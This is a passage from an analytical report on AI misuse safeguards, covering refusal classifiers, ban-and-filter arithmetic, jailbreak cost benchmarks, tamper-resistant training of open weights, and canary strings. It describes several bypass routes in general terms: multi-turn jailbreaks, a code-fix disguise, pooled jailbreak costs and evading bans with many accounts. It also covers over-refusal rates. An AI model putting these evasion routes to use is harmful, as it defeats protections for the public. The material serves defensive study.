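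Requiring everyone to pay a deposit before taking part can help with violators who might not pay a penalty later. Anyone whom a certificate exposes loses the deposit. Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, shows that deposits can make honesty the rational choice in publicly verifiable protocols, but that they must be larger when detection is less likely. If a violator would gain 10 but forfeit it if caught, the Becker condition requires a deposit above 10 when detection is 50% likely, and above 90 when it is 10% likely. People who can't afford the deposit can't take part. The scheme also assumes that a large enough financial loss would deter anyone, but a fanatic who wants a weapon may not value the money at all.

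### Elections that don't depend on trusted machines

Voting experts chose to rely on evidence rather than trust the machines. In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed that officials should use only software-independent systems, in which an undetected change or error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the election outcome. The software may still be wrong, but any error that changes the outcome has to leave evidence outside the software.

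The proposal responded to touch-screen voting machines that kept only electronic records. Voters couldn't see whether the machine had stored their choices correctly, and a recount would only have repeated what was in its memory. In the published version, Rivest (2008) argues that proving such complicated software correct is effectively impossible and recommends that officials "verify the election results, not the voting system". With optical scanning, for example, voters mark paper ballots for a scanner to count, and officials can count them by hand if someone corrupts the scanner.

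He considers several ways to check the machines instead and finds them inadequate. Officials could run test votes on election day, but malicious software might detect the test and behave properly until it ended. They could confirm that a machine is running the certified software, but that software may contain errors, and the confirmation itself can fail. According to *Voting's Hash Problem* in Zero Day, Texas officials learned weeks before the 2020 election that the process for verifying software from Election Systems and Software, a large voting machine manufacturer, had a flaw.

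Paper also has drawbacks. The *Report of the Auditability Working Group* from NIST, the American standards institute, considers a mixed system in which some machines protect strongly against undetectable errors and others give up that protection to offer the best available accessibility.

Paper ballots are useful as evidence only if someone looks at them. Rivest recommends an audit after every election, with a smaller one where the margin is large. Election officials can now use a risk-limiting audit, which limits the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. They first choose the maximum chance they will accept, called the risk limit, such as 5%. Then they draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong enough evidence that the reported winner won. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's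 result.

When the reported result is right, one common version needs on average about

2 ln(1/α)/m²

ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the winner's margin as a share of the vote. At a 5% risk limit, a ten-point margin takes about 600 ballots and a two-point margin about 15,000, almost regardless of how many people voted. An audit of a clear result is therefore far cheaper than a full recount or a proof that the software is correct.

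Detection can work even against an adversary who doesn't fear discovery, provided that correction comes before the violation does its harm. A foreign intelligence service that hacks the scanners may not care who finds out, but it still fails to install its candidate if officials count the paper ballots and correct the result. Rivest calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can correct an error without holding the election again. If investigators can also identify the culprit, detection can deter attacks too.

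Some AI safeguards can meet that condition. Inspectors who find that a company has understated its computing can correct the figure, and a developer that discovers a password was stolen can cancel it. But while officials can recount ballots, or hold a new election if the ballots are gone, they can't recall a leaked weapon design from everyone who has copied it. The only remaining options are deterrence and catching anyone building the weapon before they finish.

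Elections also have better evidence than most AI systems. Voters can check their own ballots, and a fault would go unnoticed only if thousands of them missed it. The ballot is a second record that the counting software didn't write and can't alter, although officials still have to keep the boxes locked. A log produced by the computer under inspection isn't independent in this way. The closest equivalents for AI are records kept by someone else, such as a cloud provider's bills or an electricity company's meter readings. Inspectors can use these to detect a large computation, but they contain far less information about its purpose than a ballot does about a vote.

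## The case for using both, and where the two goals conflict

Leading AI developers combine tamper resistance with tamper evidence because neither is reliable enough alone. Security engineers call this defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares it to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes line up. For AI, the layers are training that limits harmful behaviour, filters on the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand whatever gets past the rest. According to the report, every current technique is flawed, but layering them can offer much stronger protection.

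Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took this approach in 2025, when their tests couldn't rule out that new models might help someone make a biological weapon. All three reported adding tighter security, controls on use and real-time monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list the safety frameworks of a dozen companies, some of which explicitly combine the two goals. The technology company G42, for example, plans to filter prompts and watch for unusual behaviour at the second of its four risk levels. Meta and Naver plan not to release models that reach their highest risk levels.

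Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three filters each miss one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same disguise gets past every filter, one in ten still gets through.

Violators can also defeat layers one at a time, and Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed for each layer got through several. Suppose it takes about 1,000 guesses to get past any one of three filters. Getting past all three at once would take about a billion guesses. But a violator who can see which filter stopped each attempt can get past the first, keep what worked, and move on to the next, which takes only about 3,000 guesses in total. Monitoring can make each attempt risky for the violator, which another filter can't do.

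### A filter and a ban

Suppose a filter fails once in 1,000 tries and each try is independent. Someone who can try 1,000 times for free has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting a prohibited answer. Now suppose the developer also reviews blocked requests, so that each one carries a 5% chance of a permanent ban. If s is the chance that a try succeeds and b is the chance that a blocked try leads to a ban, the chance of success before the ban is

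s/(s + (1 − s)b) = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.04995) ≈ 2%.

A persistent violator can eventually get past the filter, and the review misses 19 in 20 blocked requests. Together they stop 98% of violators, however patient, because the average account lasts only about 20 tries.

The ban adds little when the filter is poor. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled violators given ten attempts get past models' safeguards about half the time. If the attempts are independent, each one succeeds about 6.7% of the time. With the same 5% chance of a ban, the violator would succeed before losing the account about 59% of the time.

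The calculation also assumes that a banned person can't come back. Someone with 50 accounts is back to a 63% chance of success. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, passing the text-message check for a fake account cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $0.26 in the United States in the year to July 2025. At the American price, 50 checks would cost $13. These are averages across online platforms, and an AI account may not need a check at all. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, new ChatGPT users no longer have to verify a phone number, though developers do before they get their first key for connecting software to its models.

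Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. A violator with that many accounts would almost certainly get past the filter in the example.

The developer can restore much of the ban's value by recognising people who return. Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing and data attached to requests. A returning violator's overall chance of success is just under 4% if the developer recognises and excludes them half the time, and about 17% if it does so one time in ten. Identity checks can also help, as long as violators can't easily buy or borrow identities.

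### Rules before the harm and liability after it

Economists have studied a similar combination of safety rules before an accident and liability afterwards. Shavell found that using both can be best when some violators aren't sued or can't pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason: firms don't know how much care a court will demand.

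Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) set out the model in an earlier version of the paper. It assumes a negligence rule, under which a firm pays for an accident only if a court decides that it took too little care. A firm that takes care x spends C(x) on it and expects accidents to do harm A(x). If R(x) is the chance that a court would find x inadequate, the firm minimises

C(x) + R(x)A(x).

Society's cost is C(x) + A(x), the cost of care plus the expected harm, so the firm ignores part of the harm whenever R(x), its chance of being held liable, is below 1. But extra care also lowers R(x), which gives the firm another reason to be careful. If the firm knows the court's standard fairly precisely, it takes too much care, because a little extra almost rules out liability. It takes too little when the standard is so uncertain that extra care hardly affects the verdict. A minimum safety rule helps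 in that second case, but it would make an overcautious firm's excess care worse. As in Shavell's model, the threat of liability allows a laxer minimum, which here can be below the level of care society wants. Where a successful suit is impossible, the rule has to require that full level.

Kolstad et al. give genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. AI developers are in a similar position because courts have little precedent for how good a misuse filter has to be. Their model therefore supports a legal minimum for safeguards alongside liability, if developers would otherwise do too little.

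Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that in this model a rule set at the right level would produce ideal care without liability, so the model gives no reason to use both. Schmitz also shows that Shavell's result depends on courts failing to raise damages to make up for the violators who escape liability. A better reason for using both, in Schmitz's view, is that people differ in wealth. Poor people have little to lose in a lawsuit, so the rule is needed to make them take basic care, while liability leads rich people to take more care when their activity is more dangerous. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* adds that liability alone falls short when potential victims can affect their own exposure and no payment can fully compensate them, as after a death.

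Schmitz's argument also applies to chatbots. A filter is the only restraint on a user with nothing to lose, while an engineer with a job and a reputation also has to worry about the log. If a developer can't tell these users apart, it can use both safeguards on everyone and make the filter somewhat laxer than it would be without the log.

If the authority can tell rich from poor, however, Schmitz finds that it should apply the rule to the poor and liability to the rich, so nobody needs to face both safeguards. Schmitz notes that this unequal treatment might be legally unacceptable. Trusted-access schemes in AI are close to this arrangement, and honest security researchers who don't qualify for them have to do the same work with a weaker tool.

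### Where the goals conflict

Violators who get a refusal learn that the developer has noticed something, so they can change the request and try again. Silent monitoring avoids this but lets the violation continue. Anthropic caught one campaign in progress, in which the Chinese company MiniMax used Claude's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. But the campaign involved more than 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic does not say whether it delayed any bans to learn more.

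The best compromise is usually to refuse dangerous requests immediately, with the same message whichever layer caught them, and to delay the ban so that violators can't tell which request caused it. In the filter example, allowing 20 more tries after the decision to ban raises the violator's chance of success from about 2% to about 4%. Watching without refusing is harder to justify, especially when someone is writing malware, because the harm falls on strangers who had no say. When a rival copies a model, much of the loss falls on the developer that chose to wait.

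Publicity creates another conflict, because a detector can deter only people who have heard of it, but they can evade it more easily once they know how it works. Anthropic named the three companies it accused and described the general pattern of repetitive prompts flooding in from coordinated accounts. It shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. A company that plants decoys can likewise announce that they exist without revealing where they are. Random inspections need even less secrecy, because the whole procedure can be public as long as nobody knows in advance which chips the inspectors will pick. If the method has to stay secret, innocent users are worse off because they can't challenge a test without knowing how it works.

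Tamper response can destroy evidence. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that could delete the key they need to start up, or ignite a thin layer of reactive particles that burns out the circuits. If the only log was on the chip, an inspector will find a dead chip and no record of what it computed. An owner with something to hide could trigger the response on purpose. To preserve the evidence, the chip can regularly send signed log entries to a machine outside the owner's control, and its tamper response can erase keys and model weights but not logs. Inspectors can also collect dead chips and compare their number with how many would normally fail. The owner bears most of the cost, including a replacement chip whenever the response goes off by accident.

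Such accidents are frequent in a large cluster. Suppose each chip has a sensor that gives one false alarm every ten years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 false alarms a day, and if each one destroyed a chip, the owner would lose a tenth of the cluster every year. Inspectors would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. Requiring two independent sensors to go off on the same day reduces false alarms to about one every four months, but a violator can then prevent the response by disabling either sensor, and a power surge might still set off both. A reasonable compromise is to pause the chip after one alarm and destroy its contents only if both sensors agree. False alarms would then interrupt some computing but destroy few chips.

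Bans have the same problem. If a filter wrongly blocks 20 of a security researcher's requests, and each block carries a 5% chance of a ban, the researcher has a 64% chance of losing the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of that year. About one appeal in ten succeeded. The error rate for all bans could be much lower, because people who run thousands of fake accounts have little reason to appeal, but some innocent users don't appeal either. Temporary suspensions and quick appeals make mistakes less harmful to users, but they also give violators more tries.

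Logging intrudes on everyone's privacy to catch a few violators. Investigators need a record of what people wrote, which may include medical details or trade secrets, while a filter can block a request without keeping a copy. O'Gara and colleagues cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor that let government agencies listen to calls. The chip was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy objections and partly because its weaknesses could have led to leaks. They also warn that AI companies might race harder if they feared monitoring would reveal their secrets to rivals.

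One proposal is to monitor only the most powerful AI hardware, disclose only the facts needed to assess a model, and perhaps reserve monitoring for harms so great that no later penalty would be enough. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so nearly all computing would stay private. This doesn't help chatbot users, because their conversations often run on those chips. A developer can protect them by having software search the logs before any person reads them, and by deleting the logs after a fixed period, such as Anthropic's 30 days. But if a violation comes to light after the deletion, its victims can no longer use the logs as evidence.

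Money and engineering time are also limited. O'Gara and colleagues expect that major changes to AI chips could take several years to reach production, while companies keep buying chips without them, so they especially value measures that can be added to existing chips. In the short run, this favours seals and inspections over built-in barriers like Petrie's security blocks.

For hosted models, the filter example gives a rough way to divide the budget. When the violator's chance of success is small, it is about ns/b, where n is the number of accounts the violator can afford, s is the filter's failure rate and b is the chance of a ban. Halving the filter's failure rate, doubling the chance of a ban or doubling the price of an account would each roughly halve the violator's chance of success, so the developer can choose whichever is cheapest. But these measures burden different people. Filters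 need extra computing, as Bengio and colleagues note, and customers may pay for it through higher prices. More bans mean more mistakes against innocent users, and more expensive accounts shut out people who can't afford them.

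## How well refusal mechanisms hold under attack

Developers need to know how often filters fail to decide how to divide a budget between filters and bans. The failure rate also bears on the first disagreement between the prevention-first and evidence-first views, over whether anyone can make violations infeasible. Getting past the safeguards on the best hosted models now takes an expert many hours or costs thousands of dollars, at least for questions about weapons. But researchers got all 21 open-weight models in a 2026 benchmark to comply with harmful requests while leaving the models' abilities largely intact.

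### Refusal training and classifiers

Refusal training is the basic safeguard in a chatbot. Developers show a model harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with helpful answers, and reward it for telling them apart. This changes when the model uses its knowledge, but the knowledge stays in the weights. A harmful request worded unlike the training examples may still get an answer. Testers call such a workaround a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject, so an attacker who has one doesn't need a new one for each question.

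Classifiers check the conversation from outside the model. Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), starts from a "constitution" that sets out which content is harmful and which is allowed. A language model generates examples of both, and developers use them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. When a new threat appears, developers can change the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

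According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), that system needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use. Further testing at Anthropic found that because each classifier saw only one side of the conversation, the pair could miss harm that is apparent only when someone reads the question and answer together. The disguises used to exploit this gap also confused the model, so a violator who got past the classifiers this way would have received worse help. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one disguise and 32% under another.

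Cunningham and colleagues closed much of the gap with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer alongside the question. It cost half as much again to run, so they put a cheap classifier in front to pick out suspicious conversations for the expensive one. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's own internal activity. At each word or piece of a word, it calculates

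p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ is a list of numbers the model has already computed while writing, w and b are learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability of harm between 0 and 1. The probe averages its readings over a short stretch of text so that one odd word doesn't block an answer. It costs almost nothing, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, whose score the system combines with its own. The combination works well because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, as good layers should.

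Paid red-teamers (people who attack a system with its owner's permission) tested each design by trying to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A technique counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The table shows how much computing power each design uses relative to Anthropic's rebuilt version of the original system.

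| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

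The final design adds much less computing: less than 1%, assuming the rebuilt system added about as much as the original's 23%. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design. Their one high-risk technique took 30 hours to find, and nobody got adequate answers to all eight questions.

The evidence that the two-stage design is harder to break is weaker, because successes were rare. At the first design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The bounty programme also didn't include everyone who might attack. No participant found a technique that answered all eight questions at the required detail against the two-stage design, but outside experts found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

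### The burden on legitimate users

Refusals fell from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, or from 3,800 blocked exchanges per million to 500. Most of this drop came before the new designs, since the rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. The rate also depends partly on the blocking threshold that developers choose for the classifier.

Even when the average rate of mistaken refusals is low, the rate for one group can be high. If biologists accounted for 1% of traffic and received all the mistaken refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would block one in 20 of their exchanges. Some tests now count mistaken refusals as failures. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that rewards models for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

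Anthropic tightened some filters and loosened others within a few months. Soon after it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government blocked foreign access to them over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic turned both off for everyone. Techzine's *Fix this code* describes the technique as surprisingly simple. The user gave the model code with known security flaws and asked for a fix, as a defender also would. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique "in over 99% of cases". In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology.

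A looser filter isn't necessarily less safe if the additional requests it allows are harmless. But no single setting suits everyone when research could be used to help or harm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps the two-version arrangement and invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted version.

### The time and money a bypass takes

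Developers can tune a test to their own product, so outside figures matter more. The UK government's AI Security Institute employs experts who try to jailbreak leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), who heads the institute's red team, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours. The team still got past the safeguards of every system it tested.

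Davies reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful subjects, so those seven hours don't show how strong a model's safeguards are in general. The difference comes from how much work developers put into each subject. More capable models aren't automatically harder to jailbreak, since capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Developers therefore have to work on resistance separately, and they can choose not to.

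FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread between companies. It combined 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 random jailbreaks and 500 chosen by an expert, and tried these in stages on harmful requests about weapons and hacking. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five subjects.

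In July 2026, 63 of the random jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the 500 jailbreaks the expert chose, 385 worked against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for these two models would cost at least $14,000.

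Some attacks may work even where the tests recorded zero successes. If 1,000 random draws all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so some 300,000 combinations could still work. The automated graders also missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgement, though they rarely counted a failure as a success.

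More importantly, Timm and colleagues used only fixed prompts, not methods that adjust an attack in response to the target's answers. Those methods take more resources but can work better on strong defences. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

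Persistence also helps people without special tools. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single requests with attacks spread over a conversation. Spreading the attack over a conversation raised the success rate from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, two of the most resistant models in the single-request test. Turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, which makes the model work through a problem before it answers, lowered the success rate of these longer attacks by 45 percentage points. A person using the model through another company's product may not know whether this mode is on.

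By late 2026, the best safeguards were strong but far from perfect. According to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. If each blocked try also carried a 5% chance of a ban, the attacker would succeed before losing the account about 22% of the time on the first and 55% on the second. Safeguards also have to keep improving to remain adequate, because jailbreaking a more capable model does more harm.

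Success rates alone don't show how much harm a jailbreak allows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they give a violator, how many topics they cover and how easy they are to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A jailbreak that takes 30 hours to unlock one mild answer would rank well below a prompt anyone can paste to get help with a nerve agent.

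### Training open weights to resist tampering

Open-weight models often have weaker refusals than closed models even before anyone alters them. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) gave models 1,849 prompts seeking help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of them, every closed frontier model on less than 16%, and the two best on less than 1%. Another FAR.AI test, *Security Stress Test* (2026), found that low-skill violators got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts. One public jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

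Better refusal training would help with this, but a violator who has the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. Tamper-resistant training is meant to prevent that. The best-known method is TAR (tamper-resistant safeguards), which dates from 2024. It repeatedly attacks a copy of the model during training:

1. Developers start with a model that already has a basic safeguard, such as one that makes it fail at dangerous biology questions.
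2. In an inner loop, they copy the weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful material, as a violator would.
3. They measure how much harmful skill the copy has regained and calculate a change to the weights that would reduce it.
4. They test the original on ordinary text and calculate a second change that would preserve its useful skills.
5. In an outer loop, they apply both changes to the original, discard the copy, and repeat with a different simulated attack.

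In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_T · E[L_T(a(θ))] + λ_R · L_R(θ).

Here a is a simulated attack, and a(θ) are the weights it leaves behind. E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is small when the attacked copy remains bad at the harmful task. L_R is the retention loss, which is small when the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity stays close to the original's. λ_T and λ_R set how much each loss counts. An exact solution would have to trace how each original weight affects every step of the attack, which takes too much compute, so TAR calculates the change for the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

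TAR's developers reported in 2024 that its safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a single update to the weights, and that the model kept its useful skills. The weakness is that developers choose the practice attacks. A violator can use different data, different settings or more steps, and can keep trying until something works.

The main alternative is to remove dangerous material before training, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated skills. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing knowledge, whereas TAR has to suppress knowledge the model already has.

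The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool can restore part of what the filter removed. Developers also have to filter the data before an expensive training run, and can't easily apply the method to a finished model. Filtering suits biology better than hacking, because a model can learn to write good software without studying pathogens, but it probably can't learn to fix security flaws without learning what they are.

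### What survived in the 2026 benchmarks

Researchers used to test each defence in their own way, which made results hard to compare and often made defences look better than they were. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defences last only several hundred when other people attack them.

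Their benchmark tested 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Six were fine-tuning on harmful material, and two were fine-tuning on harmless material, which can weaken refusals by accident. The ninth changed the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing its weights. For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can look more successful than it is. One setting made Qwen3-8B very compliant but cut its knowledge score from 59% to 18%, so its answers would have been of little use.

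Each harmful answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. In a smaller trial, being larger did not protect Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion parameters.

The added defences made little difference. Hossain and colleagues found that TAR lowered the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, more than the other defences did. But TAR also cut the model's knowledge score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. About 0.08 of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another method, CRL, trains a model to represent harmful and harmless requests very differently. It preserved the model's abilities and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning from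 0.35 to 0.26, but did little against deliberate attacks.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 fine-tuning steps with only 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a method called Booster lowered the post-attack harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but that of Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Only a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model is likely to face such limits.

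A separate benchmark, by Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, follows a model throughout an attack. A safeguard that fails after 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, though a test at the end would score them alike. Its tamper resistance integral is

TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt,

where t is the number of fine-tuning steps so far and T is the total. S(t), for safety, is the share of dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong, and C(t), for capability, is its average accuracy on three general tests. The researchers multiply the two so that a model can't score well by failing at everything. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps, tested them every 100, and scaled the result to lie between 0 and 1.

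Microsoft's small Phi-3 scored highest, at 0.358, despite having no special defence. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data may explain this, which would be consistent with the case for filtering. The best defended model, at 0.321, was a Llama 3 trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave well anyway. TAR came last, at 0.145. Its model got about 92% of the dangerous questions wrong, but also about 86% of the ordinary ones. Random guessing on four-option questions would get 75% wrong, so the model often wasn't giving a usable answer.

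The ranking is less informative near the top. The undefended comparison model, which scored 0.316, was Llama 3.1, a later version than the defended model. With only 100 questions per test, a gap of 0.005 could easily be due to chance. The formula can also rank a dangerous model above one that is far safer to release. A model that gets 40% of the dangerous questions wrong and 80% of the ordinary ones right scores 0.32, while a model that only guesses at dangerous biology and gets 40% of the ordinary questions right scores 0.30.

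On both benchmarks, TAR gains its resistance mostly by damaging the model. Neither benchmark fully tests data filtering, because TamperBench measures only whether models refuse and TamperTest didn't include the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. So filtering remains the most promising way to protect open weights, but its best results come from its developers. Even strong resistance to fine-tuning may not be enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources and without retraining.

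### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters of tamper resistance can reply that a breakable barrier is good enough if it holds until somebody responds, or if breaking it takes more effort than the attacker would find worthwhile.

This is a good argument for hosted models, since the developer can notice and respond during 30 hours of failed attempts. Delay helps much less with a downloaded model, because nobody is monitoring it. The TamperTest attack used 500 steps of eight examples each. If each step took two seconds, the attack would take 17 minutes, and one of 10,000 steps would take less than six hours. Filtering may hinder the violator more, because they would have to collect the missing material, although much of it may be available in published papers.

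Violators can also avoid the strongest safeguards by using a different model. If Grok 4.5 is capable enough for a task, a violator can get past its safeguards for about $58, so the $14,000 it might cost to jailbreak Claude adds no protection. FAR.AI's own methods show how easily people can switch, since Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful test requests, and open-weight models to rate them, because closed models often refused. Safeguards on a leading hosted model therefore add the most protection for tasks that no weaker model can do. Hossain and colleagues estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by only several months, so this protection may not last long.

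Violators can also lower the cost by sharing it. If 1,000 people split the $14,000 needed to find a universal jailbreak, each pays $14, though the jailbreak works only until the developer blocks it. They can do some of the searching on small open-weight models, where no developer can see them, because jailbreaks found on such models have worked unchanged on frontier systems, according to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*.

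Making attacks harder and more expensive is therefore enough to stop people who are curious or acting on impulse, and to keep customers from weakening a model's refusals by accident. On the best hosted models, it probably also stops most individuals with a serious purpose, who have neither a professional red team's skills nor $14,000 to spend, unless a weaker model would serve them as well. It won't stop a criminal group that expects to earn millions from an attack. A state can hire people as skilled as the AI Security Institute's red team, which has needed hours rather than months to get past refusals. Anyone willing to spend an afternoon can remove current refusal mechanisms from an open-weight model, so these mechanisms do little to prevent misuse of anything such a model can already do.

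## Whether canaries catch violators who expect them

Because refusal mechanisms can fail, developers also need ways to find out about violations. Canaries, which nobody has a legitimate reason to use, are among the cheapest. Four kinds matter for AI:

- A marker string in a test set shows that a developer trained a model on the test.
- A random sequence planted in training data shows that a model memorised the data, or that someone trained on it without permission.
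- A hidden behaviour in a model shows that another model is a stolen or altered copy.
- A decoy password or machine reveals an intruder.

Whether a canary catches a violator who expects it depends a lot on who controls the system that contains it. An intruder in a network that the defender set up may be unable to tell a decoy from the real thing without accessing it. A developer who trains on a test, or a thief who runs a stolen model, has the canary on their own machines and can look for it in private.

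### Marker strings in test sets

A test of a model's abilities is unreliable if the model saw the answers during training. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes how BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, therefore includes a unique string of characters in each task. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If they don't, the trained model may be able to recite the string, and outsiders can check by asking it to. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, an essay on LessWrong, many later tests use markers built around BIG-bench's, so that a developer who filtered for one would remove the others too.

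This may not have worked well. The essay lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro among the models that reproduce the string. For GPT-4, the tasks themselves had also leaked. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test of 19 tasks in which GPT-4-base, the version without chat training, perfectly recalled large portions of the code for at least four.

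A model that recites a canary string may not have seen the tests, because people also put the string in articles about evaluation. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, tries to distinguish between these two explanations. Its marker appears in public files and on every item of an unpublished set of questions. If a model produces the marker but its developer never had the public files, the private questions must have leaked. Few developers could show that they never had the files, since anyone can copy them. A separate marker for each set would give a clearer answer. The checker looks for exact matches first, then for near matches, because a model may reproduce a marker imperfectly. One wrong character in the 28-character marker still gives a similarity of 96%.

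A canary can fail even when nobody is cheating. Google filters its training data for the text of test questions and ignores the canary. *Reasons to care about canary strings* argues that this is weaker than filtering for the canary, because it can miss related material that doesn't repeat a question. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replies that it is stronger, because it catches copied questions even when the canary wasn't copied with them. The commenter would use both filters.

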